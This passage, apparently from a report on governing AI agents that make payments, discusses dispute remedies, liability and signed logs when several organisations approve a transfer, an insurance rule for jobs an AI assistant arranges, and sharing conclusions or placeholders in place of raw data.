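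The agent should therefore check its authority again just before it commits. The common rules can also provide a cooling-off period, name an arbitrator and specify what evidence counts in a dispute. These remedies work only as fast as people do, so they are of little use for a payment that becomes final in ten seconds.

### Liability and shared data

When several organisations approve a bad payment, each may blame the others. Separate signatures show who approved it, but as *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* points out, they don't prevent the bad decision. In ATI, an organisation can delete the latest entries from its signed log without being detected, and whoever holds the signing key could write a false history. An outside witness that regularly records the state of each log would make such tampering harder, but it would be another party to pay and trust.

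The organisations can also settle in advance who bears a loss. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a rule for jobs that an AI assistant arranges on a person's behalf. The assistant must sign before any money is released, and so must either the person or an underwriter (a company that insures the job). If the underwriter approves and the person pays the premium, the job is insured. To go ahead without insurance, the person must first acknowledge that they bear the full risk. The insurance can pay for a loss, but it can't recover a stolen identity or leaked data.

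Like replication, joint approval increases the risk of a leak, because more organisations have to see the invoice. Once data has reached another organisation, the sender can't take it back. Even when the content stays private, certificates and logs can reveal which companies deal with each other and how often.

Organisations can sometimes share a conclusion instead of the underlying data. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customer records. They also describe ways for an agent to prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, for example to prove that an account holds enough money without revealing the balance. Another method replaces names and account numbers with placeholders until the message reaches a recipient with permission to see them. But a supervisor that sees only a placeholder can't compare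 the account number on the invoice with its own records, so at least some of the supervisors that approve the €40,000 transfer need to see the real number.
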